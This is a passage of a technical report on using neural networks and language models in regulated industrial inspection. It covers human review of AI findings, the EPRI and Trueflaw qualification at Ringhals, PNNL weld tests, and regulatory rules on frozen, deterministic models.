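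These results are only weak evidence that loafing is rare among inspectors. About a third of the partner's report was wrong, so the checkers could see it was unreliable, and Bertović thinks they may have worked harder to compensate. A model that is right 95% of the time would give reviewers much less reason to stay alert.

Practitioners told Bertović that in the chemical industry, the supervisor who reviews an inspection usually checks only the reporting sheet, not the data. This can catch a missing signature or an impossible coordinate, but not a missed flaw. German rules for the most critical nuclear components require two independent manual ultrasonic tests, but experts told her that plants do not always ensure the tests are independent.

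Whether the first reader is a person or a machine may make little difference to how well reviewers catch its errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which all the advice came from people, but researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. By contrast, a breast-screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that second readers' odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high if the reading came from an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because it wrongly flagged more healthy patients.

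### Testing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers read the data before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the answer still influences reviewers once they see it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms first and then saw the AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Software should therefore save the first reading and require reviewers to give evidence from the image before they change it. To catch flaws the model didn't flag, the reviewer has to search all the data first, which takes as much work as a second full inspection.

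The model's explanations are a less dependable safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A reviewer could check a finding more easily from a link to the original echo and its measured arrival time than from a fluent paragraph about why the echo looks like a crack.

Two readers who work separately can find many of each other's misses. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of 3,902 brain scans, software flagged 24 haemorrhages that one radiologist had missed. A second radiologist had found 16 of them but missed the other eight. Separate readings help less if both readers see the same model output first. In the 2025 study *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI assistance raised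 a measure of agreement between radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination. Some of the added agreement was probably on the right answer, but readers who follow the same tool will also tend to share its mistakes.

Operators can look for shared misses by auditing a random sample of the data that neither the reviewers nor the model flagged. In the brain-scan study, both radiologists and all three programs passed 3,517 scans as normal, and experts reviewed only the other 385. If an auditor re-examined 300 of the 3,517 and found no haemorrhage, more than 30 could still remain among the 3,517 at 95% confidence. Like random excavations, such audits are a slow way to find rare misses, and the auditor is also subject to the low-prevalence effect.

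Using seeded flaws is faster here too, and it keeps targets from becoming too rare. To test a human reviewer, the organisers also need to seed the model's errors, by adding false findings to its list and removing true ones. If a reviewer notices 42 of 60 removed findings, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 81%. This measurement matters because the probability of detection (POD) figures in common use cover only a system's technical ability to detect a flaw, as *Human Factors in der POD* (Bertovic, Given and colleagues, 2022) points out.

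Reviewers should not be able to tell seeded cases from real ones. Bertović describes experienced inspectors who spent hours on an area they would normally cover much faster, because they feared that their superiors were evaluating them. They worked as usual again once researchers promised anonymity. A test that reviewers recognise would therefore overstate how well they usually perform. Seeded errors are also useful in training. Bertović cites research in which people who experienced an aid's failures during training checked its output more thoroughly afterwards, while telling people that an aid could fail was not enough.

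Limits on reviewers' workload are sensible, but there is little evidence for any particular number of hours or findings. The workload depends mostly on how many false calls reach the reviewer. At three minutes each, all 518 findings from the weld example would take about 26 hours to review, while the 112 that the three-way verifier referred would take less than six. An operator could set the limit by comparing how often reviewers catch seeded errors at different points in a shift.

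Reviewers also need the authority to override the model, whatever the law requires of human oversight. Overriding helps only when the reviewer is right more often than the model in the cases where they disagree. In the fracture study, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76. A single reviewer is less reliable than such a majority, as the trainees who changed correct sizes showed. If one reviewer wants to remove a finding or reduce its size, a new measurement or a second reader who has not seen the first decision should settle the matter before the part returns to service.

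## Has a combination of AI and human analysts passed a regulated qualification?

At least one combination has passed, in 2025, when a neural network and human analysts qualified for an ultrasonic inspection at Ringhals, a nuclear plant in Sweden. The network, which does not produce language, marks parts of a recording for review, and the analysts decide what each marked signal means. Nearly all the public evidence comes from EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw, which developed the system together and have an interest in its success.

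### Four miles of data

The inspection covers the vessel head, the thick steel lid of a pressurised water reactor. Metal tubes pass through it at 60 to 80 points, called penetrations, and let operators control the reaction. The Palisades crack was in one of these tubes. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reports that a US rule of September 2008 set requirements for qualifying the ultrasonic procedures and personnel (OECD-NEA, 2022). EPRI's Materials Reliability Program later arranged a performance demonstration for them.

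A probe scans each tube from the inside, commonly by time-of-flight diffraction. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the recording from one head to four miles of data, in which the indications that need a closer look take up about a quarter of an inch, or one part in a million. Analysts review the recording in shifts around the clock while the reactor is out of service. The article cites a PNNL estimate of 90 minutes per penetration, or 117 hours for a head with 78 penetrations.

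The network searches for the arc that a flaw's tip produces across neighbouring scan positions and for a break in the lateral wave, which usually means a flaw at the tube's inner surface. It flags a short region of the recording but doesn't mark where in the region the signal lies. It runs on a computer at the plant, so the data never leave the site.

The developers trained the network on recordings from retired heads, new heads and test pieces. All the flaws in those recordings ran along the tube, so the developers added virtual flaws that ran around the tube to the training data. Tests on physical specimens were therefore needed to find out whether the network could detect real flaws of that kind.

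### The 2022 field trial

In *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022), EPRI describes four tests of the network.

| Test | Share of data flagged | Detection result |
|---|---|---|
| Old recordings from a US plant where analysts had repeatedly missed or misread flaws | 13% | The network flagged the flawed regions in every recording |
| A new head with 65 penetrations, before service | Under 1% | None reported |
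| Field trial at a US plant, 78 penetrations | 2% | Same results as the conventional inspection |
| Mock qualification on test pieces | 13% to 59% | The network flagged every flawed region |

The first result suggests that the network can find some flaws that the analysts miss. However, EPRI chose recordings in which the flaws had already been located, so the test does not estimate how many unknown flaws the network would miss. EPRI does not name the plant, but the description resembles Palisades.

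In the field trial, EPRI's analysts worked in parallel with the plant's inspection company and kept their results separate. They began with data from the previous outage, when the plant was shut down for maintenance. The network flagged about 5% of the data, and the review took four hours. An analyst estimated that the same work would have taken nearly three days without the network.

Many of the flags came from a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the network on three files from the previous outage, and the flag rate fell to 2%. They then used benchmark data to check that the new version still detected flaws, since a network that learns to ignore a pattern at the tube end might also ignore a crack there. EPRI does not say whether the benchmark contained such cracks, so it is unclear how much reassurance the check gives.

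The retrained network then screened the new data from all 78 penetrations and cut the amount that analysts had to read from 4.4 miles to 463 feet, or roughly 1.8 metres out of 90 for each penetration. The analysts spent about four minutes on each penetration and reached the same results as the inspection company.

This agreement is limited evidence. Nobody cut the tubes open, so a crack that both analyses missed would not have shown up as a disagreement. EPRI also does not report how many relevant indications there were. If the head had only two or three, a network that misses one flaw in five could easily have flagged them all.

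EPRI also classified the causes of the flags. About 56% came from the weld or from mechanical marks, and about 13% had no cause that the analysts could identify. EPRI counts only that 13% as false flags. If the flags were judged as findings, every flag on sound metal would be a false call, including those caused by weld echoes. These flags are acceptable because they only mark places for someone to check.

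A second trial followed in 2023. In a guide for utilities, EPRI (2025) reports that one trial shortened the review from four days to about four hours and that one utility finished in under three hours.

### When does screening make an inspection more reliable?

It is easy to show that screening saves time but harder to show that it is reliable, because it has two opposite effects on reliability. An analyst who reads 2% of the data is less likely to get tired or distracted, but will miss any flaw the network doesn't flag. If the analyst reads only the flagged regions, the combined POD is the network's POD multiplied by the analyst's retention, as with any proposer and verifier.

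Suppose an analyst who reads the whole recording finds 90% of flaws, and one who reads only the flagged regions recognises 97% of the flaws in them. Screening then improves the inspection if the network flags more than 0.90 / 0.97, or 92.8%, of flaws. To show this with 95% confidence, the network must flag all the flaws in a test of at least 40.

EPRI argues that analysts' improved concentration makes inspections more reliable. This is plausible, given how many flaws analysts have missed when the signal was visible in the recording. But EPRI's four tests did not compare how many flaws analysts find with and without the network, so the size of the gain in reliability is unknown.

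### EPRI's proposed qualification

EPRI's proposal treats the network as part of the inspection procedure. A procedure has to be capable of detecting every flaw in the test, whereas an individual analyst may be allowed some misses. The proposal has these steps:

1. The developer gives the network to the qualification body, which runs the test. From then on, any change to the network invalidates the qualification.
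2. Technicians record data from test pieces in the usual way, and the network flags regions for review.
3. The qualification body checks the flags against the known flaws. If the network has missed a single flawed region, the attempt fails and no analyst sits the examination.
4. If the network has flagged them all, a candidate reviews the flagged regions and reports any flaws. The usual limits on misses and false calls apply to the candidate's report.

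Testing the network first shows which component failed. Otherwise, a candidate could fail for missing a flaw that never appeared on the screen.

The last step is just as important because it applies the false-call limit to the person rather than the network, so developers can make the network very sensitive. In the mock qualification, it flagged up to 59% of the data. EPRI explains that the test pieces were full of flaws, and the network still left many sound regions unflagged. Even so, the outline sets no upper limit on flags. A network that flagged everything would pass the third step and leave the candidate with a conventional examination, which would be safe but would make the network no help. Only field data can show whether the network saves any work.

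The mock test used more than five times the data that a procedure qualification normally requires. It included small and large flaws, networks of fine surface cracks, and flaws running along, around and at an angle to the tube. EPRI ran the test itself, so it was not a qualification. It also tested only the neural network, since it was scored on whether a person would have had the chance to see each flaw.

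### Ringhals

Swedish rules require qualified inspection systems for reactor pressure vessels and certain other components, according to Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*. The utility, which operates Ringhals, wanted to shorten outages by using the network as a primary examination tool, which would screen all the data before the analysts saw them. Leif Esp, an EPRI manager who worked on the project, told the EPRI Journal that he and his colleagues considered this an aggressive first step.

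The Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) issued the qualification and WesDyne carried out the inspection, according to Trueflaw's press release *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). ASNT's trade magazine notice *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* follows the press release closely and adds no independent evidence.

Ringhals had no test pieces, so EPRI sent the ones from its US programme, and the Swedish body approved them. The EPRI Journal describes an open test, on pieces inspectors could study beforehand, and a blind test, on similar pieces with flaws in unknown places. In the blind test, the network had to identify every flaw before any analyst could review the data. It did, and the analysts then took their own test. They received the areas the network had flagged but could also open the rest of the recording, so they had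 a chance to find a flaw it had not flagged. Under EPRI's original outline, they would not have had that chance.

"Everybody who took the test ended up passing with the AI," Esp said. The article does not report how many people took it, how many flaws the pieces contained or how many false calls the candidates made. It also mentions no comparison group without the network, so the pass rate does not show that the network helped.

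Vattenfall then used the system in two consecutive outages. In the first, the analysts did not trust the network, so they also reviewed all the data by hand. After several days they were confident that it was not missing anything, and in the second outage they relied on it from the start. According to a presentation by EPRI (2025), however, a Level III technician reviewed only the flagged areas in the June 2025 outage. The accounts are compatible if the presentation describes the qualified procedure and the full review was an extra precaution that the analysts later dropped.

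The full review was a sensible precaution, but its value as a test of the network depends on how many flaws the heads contained. If there were none, several days without a miss would not be evidence of the network's detection rate. The analysts could also see the flags while they checked, so automation bias may have made them less thorough in the unflagged regions.

The time savings are better documented, though this evidence also comes from the developers' side. Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* reports that the system cut data-review effort at Ringhals Unit 3 by up to 95%. By August 2026, EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) listed the system as qualified at Ringhals Units 3 and 4.

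### How much does passing prove?

Neither SQC nor the Swedish regulator appears to have published a report on the Ringhals test. *Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) sets out SQC's general rules, which show what a qualification in Sweden normally involves. The document predates the Ringhals case, and the examiners may have asked for more than these rules require.

Under these rules, a procedure must detect and correctly characterise every defect at or above a target size. There should generally be at least ten defects. A defect counts as detected if it is reported within 10 mm of its true position, and false calls may not exceed 20% of the number of defects. Analysts take a blind test in which they must find at least 80% of the defects if there are ten or more, and all of them if there are fewer. They may not miss any defect at least as deep as the largest acceptable crack.

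Because ten defects is a small sample, finding all of them supports a POD of only 74% at 95% confidence. The table shows how often a network would flag every flaw in tests of different sizes, assuming independent results.

| True share of flaws the network flags | Passes with 10 flaws | Passes with 20 flaws | Passes with 40 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
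| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

A network that misses one flaw in ten would therefore pass a ten-flaw test about a third of the time. The 80% rule for analysts is more lenient. An analyst who finds eight flaws out of ten has demonstrated a probability of detection of only 49% at 95% confidence, although the actual standard is stricter because analysts must not miss deep cracks.

The Swedish rules require a technical justification in addition to the test. In it, the inspection company uses physics, modelling and experiments to explain why the method should work, including on defect types that the test pieces lack. The justification for an ultrasonic probe can start from how sound reflects off a crack, but one for a neural network has to rely more on test results, because nobody can derive from the network's parameters how it will respond to an unfamiliar crack.

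More test data could close much of this gap with little effort, though the number of physical flaws available limits how much can be collected. Once technicians have recorded a set of specimens, running the network on them takes minutes, while testing each additional human candidate takes days.

### A commercial tool on dissimilar metal welds

PNNL has tested another Trueflaw network for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The network analyses dissimilar metal welds, which join parts made of different metals, such as a steel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe. Analysts normally examine these welds with sound beams at several angles and have to review each beam's data separately. The network searches the data from all the beams and combines related responses into a list of indications with positions, which is closer to a finding than a flagged region is.

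Elen and colleagues scanned test pieces whose flaws were mostly thermal fatigue cracks, following the procedure used to produce the network's training data. A Level III inspector then compared each indication with the known flaws. The April 2025 version of the network detected 92.5% of the flaws, with 95% bounds of 81.5% and 99.2%, and missed three.

Three misses at that rate imply a total of 40 flaws. That is too few to show a POD of 90% with 95% confidence, which takes 76 flaws when three misses are allowed. The evidence is weaker still if some of the 40 are the same flaw counted from both sides of a weld, which is possible because PNNL scanned each weld from both sides.

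The network's precision was 0.44, so it reported roughly 47 false indications along with the 37 real ones. Elen and colleagues also give a "false call probability" of 44%, but they do not say what it is a share of. It cannot be the share of indications that were false, because a precision of 0.44 puts that at 56%.

These counts leave out duplicates. The network often marked the same crack several times, because the crack's tip and body return separate echoes and some echoes reach the probe by indirect paths. In one published example, four of the six indications came from the same crack.

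A later version found every flaw but made more false calls. In *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, Elen reports the same pattern for versions from April and July 2025. If the later version faced the same 40 flaws, its perfect score supports a POD of at least 92.8% for that mix of flaws. It does not show that the later version is better at telling flaws from sound metal, because lowering the earlier version's threshold might have had a similar effect. Even ignoring the false calls, if two equally good versions disagreed on three flaws, the later one would have a one in eight chance of finding all three. If Trueflaw knew which flaws the earlier version had missed, the second result is also less independent than the first.

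PNNL's test does not contradict the Ringhals result, because the welds are a different component and PNNL measured the network without an analyst. An analyst could have dismissed many of the 47 false indications, but an analyst who looked only at the network's list could not have found the three missed flaws. Under EPRI's proposed scheme, the April version would have failed before any candidate took the test.

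In the United States, the reactor-head network is not yet part of a qualified inspection. The EPRI Journal reported in August 2026 that three US plants use it for oversight, meaning the utility uses it to check an inspection company's conventional analysis of the data. This use needs no qualification, and it is also safer, because a flaw the network misses can still appear in the company's report. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* lists a January 2026 meeting with industry, with a talk on developing an AI qualification protocol. PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* describes the laboratory's evaluation of an AI screening tool as work in progress.

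### The older precedent in steam generators

Nuclear plants used automated analysis long before Trueflaw's network. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes that separate the reactor's cooling water from the water that turns to steam. Technicians inspect these tubes by sending an eddy current probe through them. According to Elen and colleagues, automated software already helps human inspectors analyze the probe's signals.

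How US plants usually organise this work matters as much as the software. A primary and a secondary analyst each review all the data without seeing the other's results. If they disagree about a signal, a senior analyst, called a resolution analyst, examines it and decides. Software can do one of the two analyses.

This is double reading with a verifier at the end, which gave a POD of 0.975 in the earlier example of two independent searches. If the same two searches run in sequence, with software that has a POD of 0.95 screening the data and an analyst recognising 90% of the flaws it flags, the combination finds only 85.5% of flaws. Real analysts would probably do better than 90% on a short list of flagged regions, but they would have to recognise every flagged flaw just to match the software's 95%.

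The parallel arrangement takes more work because someone still has to read everything, which Vattenfall wanted to avoid. In its first outage, Ringhals came close to the steam-generator arrangement, except that the analysts did not work blind. In the second, it gave up most of the protection against anything the network missed in order to go faster.

In the steam-generator scheme, a flaw that both analyses miss still goes undetected. This would become more likely if two programs with similar rules or training data replaced both human analyses.

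### What a language model would need

The Ringhals network did one small job under conditions the examiners could reproduce. A general language model lacks most of these advantages by default, though an operator could supply some of them.

| Feature of the Ringhals system | Why it helped | Could a language model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow task: flag a region or leave it | Examiners can mark each answer right or wrong | Yes, if software accepts only fixed answers for each region |
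| A fixed procedure and network | The version that passed is the version in use | Yes, on the operator's own computers. It is harder with an online service that the supplier updates |
| Known flaw types and existing test pieces | The test can cover the flaws that matter | Only for a task as narrow as this one |
| Training on the same kind of recording | The network has seen many similar signals | Partly, through further training |
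| Human disposition | Excess flags cost time and do not fail the test | Yes, if the model's role ends at flagging |

SQC requires a procedure that leaves no room for free interpretation, so that anyone who follows it reaches the same conclusion. For a language model, the procedure would therefore have to fix the model's version, the prompt, and the settings that control the model's choice of words. Otherwise, an analyst could rephrase the question until the answer looked right, and would be using a different procedure each time.

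Detection is the larger obstacle. A model under EPRI's scheme would have to flag every flaw in the test, and none of the language models discussed so far has shown anything close to that. The one that Liu and colleagues tested found about 8% of the flaws in X-ray images when it worked without a detector. That result is weak evidence about newer or specially trained models and no direct evidence about tube recordings. There seem to be no published results for language models on tube recordings, but a developer could test a model fairly cheaply on recordings from open test pieces before approaching a qualification body.

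If such a model succeeded, it would do the same job as the Ringhals network, probably more slowly. The qualified step would not use its ability to write, and the qualification would not cover anything else it wrote. At Ringhals, the network's flags do not indicate a flaw's type, depth or severity, which the analysts judge. A language model that made those judgements would need separate tests of each, including depth measurements within a stated tolerance.

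A more realistic approach would use a qualified network for detection and a language model for the paperwork. EPRI found during the 2022 trial that automating clerical records could save time and prevent mistakes. Its own projects divide the work similarly, with language models listed under document generation and knowledge management, and computer vision under ultrasonic testing (EPRI, 2026). There appears to be no public example of a language model being submitted for qualification for a regulated inspection, although an unsuccessful or confidential attempt might not have been made public.

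## What do regulators and standards allow a language model to do in inspection?

No rule or standard discussed here lets an operator rely on a language model's findings in a regulated inspection. A draft European rule for medicines would bar such models from critical work, and a guidance note for ships and offshore structures leaves them out. European guidance for nuclear plants and an ASTM guide for X-ray images both require a model to stay the same after testing, which many hosted language models do not. Many US nuclear plants already use language models to search documents and prepare paperwork, but they do not take *credit* for the output, meaning that they do not count it towards meeting an inspection requirement.

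### Nuclear plants: qualify whatever influences the analyst

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) has the most detailed guidance. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) describes four ways to use a trained model.

| Use of the model | What needs qualification |
|---|---|
| Analysts examine all the data, and the model checks it separately | The model, because its results may bias the analysts |
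| Analysts examine all the data with the model's alerts on screen | The model, because its alerts influence the analysts |
| Analysts examine only the areas the model flags | Detection and positioning, plus flaw type and size if the model reports them |
| The model works alone | Detection, positioning, flaw type and size |

ENIQ concludes that every use needs qualification, including separate checking, though it concedes that checking might seem exempt because the human analysis still takes place. Practice in the United States is less strict. Three plants there use Trueflaw's network to check a conventional analysis without having qualified the network. By ENIQ's reasoning, a language model that told an analyst "probably weld geometry" would need qualification even if the analyst made the final decision.

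The software must also be *frozen*, meaning its training has ended and its parameters no longer change. Otherwise, the model in service would differ from the one that was tested. ENIQ sketches a way to keep improving a model under this rule. The frozen version carries out inspections while a copy learns from the new data, and the plant can use the copy's results only once the copy is part of the next qualified version.

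ENIQ recommends one blind trial for a trained model, in place of the usual open trial of the procedure and blind trial of the analysts. The trial should include especially difficult flaws, which may include types that were rare in the model's training data. An examiner cannot tell which types were rare if the supplier does not disclose that data.

ENIQ also suggests monitoring the false-call rate as an early warning. A model has far more chances to make a false call on sound metal than to miss a flaw, so unfamiliar data should first cause a rise in false calls. In the ORNL experiments that Sun and colleagues reported, however, changing the probe cut both detections and false calls to zero, so an operator should investigate a fall as well as a rise. If a network normally flags 2% of 10,000 independent regions, chance alone would rarely take the count outside about 160 to 240.

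ENIQ's recommended practice is guidance, and national requirements differ. It is still current, as ENIQ (2026) added it to the fifth issue of its general methodology. In *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry*, participating qualification bodies considered ENIQ's framework flexible enough for machine learning. However, the practice focuses on supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and it dates from before multimodal language models were widely available.

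The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appears to have no comparable text on assisted analysis. It sponsors research on the subject, partly because, according to PNNL, the industry may run short of certified analysts. Elen and colleagues say current work focuses on assisting analysts rather than fully automating examinations. For now, a plant seeking credit for an assisted ultrasonic procedure would presumably have to pass the existing performance demonstration, such as the one under ASME Appendix VIII.

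Approval for one component does not carry over to another. EPRI notes that the automated eddy current procedures for steam generator tubes do not apply to the tubes of other heat exchangers, although the tubes look alike.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a report written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), considers how regulation could safely enable AI. A related ONR route map lists generative AI among the technologies that operators use or have proposed. Neither document gives permission to use a language model for inspection.

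### Radiography and aviation

For digital X-ray images, ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers software that helps a person decide, but not software that makes the final decision itself. The software must be *deterministic*, giving the same output for the same input, and its code and parameters must stay fixed after qualification. The guide allows deep learning if training ends before qualification.

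A language model with fixed settings could in principle meet these conditions if a person reviewed its results. The guide does not guarantee that such a model would perform well enough. It treats a missed flaw as worse than a false call and accepts that some good parts will be scrapped at a safe threshold.

Aviation regulators are still developing their rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI that assists people or works with them in a team, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

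EASA (2026) has also drafted a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which explores techniques and uses that its earlier guidance did not cover, including automation with no person present. The draft appears to cover large language models, although EASA's announcement does not mention them. If it does, EASA is working out how to assess these models, but their inclusion would not amount to approval of any particular use.

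The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service. The roadmap is a plan for future work and sets no test for qualifying a language model. An aircraft inspection that used a language model would still need probability-of-detection (POD) evidence of the kind MIL-HDBK-1823A describes.

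### Medicines: a ban that may not survive

The clearest restriction on language models is in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft annex to the European rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It concerns AI in critical work, meaning work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Using a model to inspect glass vials for cracks would count as critical, because a wrong answer could lead to the release of a leaking vial.

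The draft allows only static, deterministic models in critical work. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that a language model's output is suitable.

The draft bases this exclusion on the requirement for identical outputs, but that requirement does not fully justify it. An operator can set a language model to always choose the most probable token and run it on fixed hardware and software. Its output may then be repeatable, but the draft's wording would still exclude the model.

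Other parts of the draft would be useful in any industry. It requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. Brian Drapeau points out in *Pharmaceutical Technology* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process. Under the draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less because a person will check its output must also monitor that person's performance and may have to review every output, as Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*.

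GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed banning particular technologies and asked for risk-based rules. On 30 June and 1 July 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on possible safeguards. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes the exclusion as under reassessment. According to Drapeau, EMA's inspectors' group aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, still treated the annex as a draft in the 19 October update of its guide, *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

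In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that companies follow seven steps to assess a model's credibility for one defined use. Drapeau sees this as a judgement about that use, rather than a claim about the system, as in conventional validation.

### Ships, offshore structures and wind turbines

Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and offshore structures, have published guidance on AI. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) excludes language models from its scope. It also excludes machine learning built into a larger system, so it would not cover a trained detector that fed its results to a language model. These exclusions don't prohibit either technology, but they leave operators without an agreed way to assess it.

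Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* deals directly with inspection. It is advisory, does not replace any mandatory qualification, and leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people and organisations.

There may be no specific rule for using AI to inspect wind turbine blades, judging by the headline of a trade magazine article, Windtech International's *Blade Inspection Runs on AI but No Rule Book Exists Yet*. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* offers a general set of assurance activities for machine learning. An operator could use them to organise the evidence for a system like Malikussaid and Gohar's, but would still have to decide how small a crack the inspection needs to find.

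Acceptance by insurers and lawyers also matters. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT, 2026) published a report on what regulators, insurers and lawyers would need before accepting automated decisions. An insurer could refuse to cover an inspection that relies on such decisions, even where no regulation forbids it.

### When does the EU's AI Act apply?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, so a language model and a small neural network doing the same inspection job would face the same duties. An inspection tool could count as *high-risk* in two ways.

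The first concerns products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by EU laws listed in the Act and needs an independent conformity assessment. The listed laws include one on pressure equipment. Software that shuts down a pressure vessel when it senses a leak could count as a safety component. Software that an inspection company uses to read scans of the same vessel years later probably would not, because it is not part of the vessel.

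The second covers certain uses, including safety components in the management and operation of gas, water, heating and electricity supplies. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety. A model that a gas pipeline operator relied on to find cracks could plausibly fit this description, while one that retrieved old reports probably would not. The Act also exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk and do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

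High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. The supplier must declare the accuracy and how it was measured, but the Act sets no minimum POD. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. These duties would support a sound inspection, but a supplier could meet the duty to declare accuracy with an average score that gives little information about the largest flaw the system can miss.

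The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for products. Aviation follows a separate route, and EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Position on language models |
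|---|---|---|
| ENIQ's practice on machine learning | Guidance, in use | Concentrates on supervised models and requires frozen software |
| ASTM's guide for X-ray images | Voluntary guide, 2021 edition | Possible only with fixed, repeatable software and human review |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposal from November 2025 | Cover data-driven AI in general |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Draft, comments closed on 12 August | Appears to include them |
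| FAA's roadmap | Plan from 2024 | Sets no requirements |
| Annex 22 | Draft | Barred from critical work, under reassessment |
| Bureau Veritas' guidelines | Guidance | Outside the scope |
| Lloyd's Register's note | Advisory guidance | Covers AI in inspection generally |
| EU AI Act | In force, high-risk duties postponed | Depends mainly on the use |

### Answers that vary between runs

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so it can give different answers to the same question. If it labeled a faint echo a crack in 70% of runs, two runs would disagree 42% of the time. An analyst who ran it three times would have a 66% chance of getting at least one "no crack" and could choose that answer.

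Always taking the most probable token removes most of this variation. Answers from a hosted service may still vary, because the way a busy server groups its calculations can change the rounding, and therefore which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Running the model on the operator's own computer with fixed software gives more control, but neither measure makes the answers more accurate.

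A language model could still be acceptable if its output varies between runs. Drapeau notes that medicine manufacturers already manage people whose judgement varies, and probability of detection (POD) studies include differences between inspectors. The model could go through the same kind of study, with the number of runs and the rule for combining their results fixed in advance. But ASTM's guide and the draft Annex 22 both require repeatable output, and no regulator appears to have accepted either approach for a language model in a credited inspection.

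### Hosted models that change

A supplier can replace a hosted model, edit its hidden instructions or adjust its safety filters without telling the operator. Any of these changes could invalidate the test results. Drapeau says that a change the manufacturer cannot observe is a problem first for the supply contract and then for the procedure.

An operator can avoid the problem by storing a model with fixed weights on its own computers. It can then detect any change to the model's file by using a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. The prompt and the image software need the same protection.

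If only a hosted model is available, the operator can send it a set of reference images before each inspection and compare the answers with earlier ones. A 95% chance of detecting a change that affects 5% of answers requires 59 images, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A change that affects 1% of answers requires 299. This check works only if an unchanged model gives the same answers each time, and it cannot detect a change made during the inspection.

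The Swedish examiners accepted a fixed network on a local computer at Ringhals, and ENIQ's practice endorses the same principle. There is no public example of a regulator accepting this arrangement for a language model. Local hosting may also limit the operator to less accurate models. In the chip benchmark by Ji and colleagues, the downloadable Gemma 4 31B detected defects about as well as chance, although larger downloadable models might do better.

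### Too many possible inputs and answers

Unlike a trained detector, which accepts one kind of image and returns a few kinds of answer, a general language model accepts almost any image or question and can reply with any text. Annex 22 would require a manufacturer to describe all common and rare variations in a model's input, which is impossible for a model this open-ended.

Engineers usually respond by narrowing the task. Software can accept only scans from a listed combination of part and probe, send the model a fixed prompt and allow three answers for each region: "flag", "do not flag" and "undecided". Annex 22 suggests an "undecided" result when confidence is very low. EPRI describes two suitable formats for ultrasonic data. The model can flag a region or draw a box around the indication itself. Drawing a box requires more detailed training data and a more complex model.

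Structured output makes an answer easy to mark as right or wrong, but the answer can still be wrong. It also does not restrict the input. If an earlier inspector's note, such as "root geometry", remains on an image, a multimodal model can read it and repeat the conclusion. Regulated qualification already accepts restricted answers from trained networks, but no regulator appears to have accepted a language model restricted in this way.

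### Training data that nobody outside can inspect

Annex 22 requires test data that developers have not used to train the model. Drapeau argues that a manufacturer cannot prove this for a language model trained on a vast amount of undisclosed text. This is a serious problem for a test made from old documents, but an inspection test can avoid it because Annex 22 allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training ends. If an operator stores a fixed model in January and a laboratory makes new cracks in March, recordings of those cracks cannot be in the training data.

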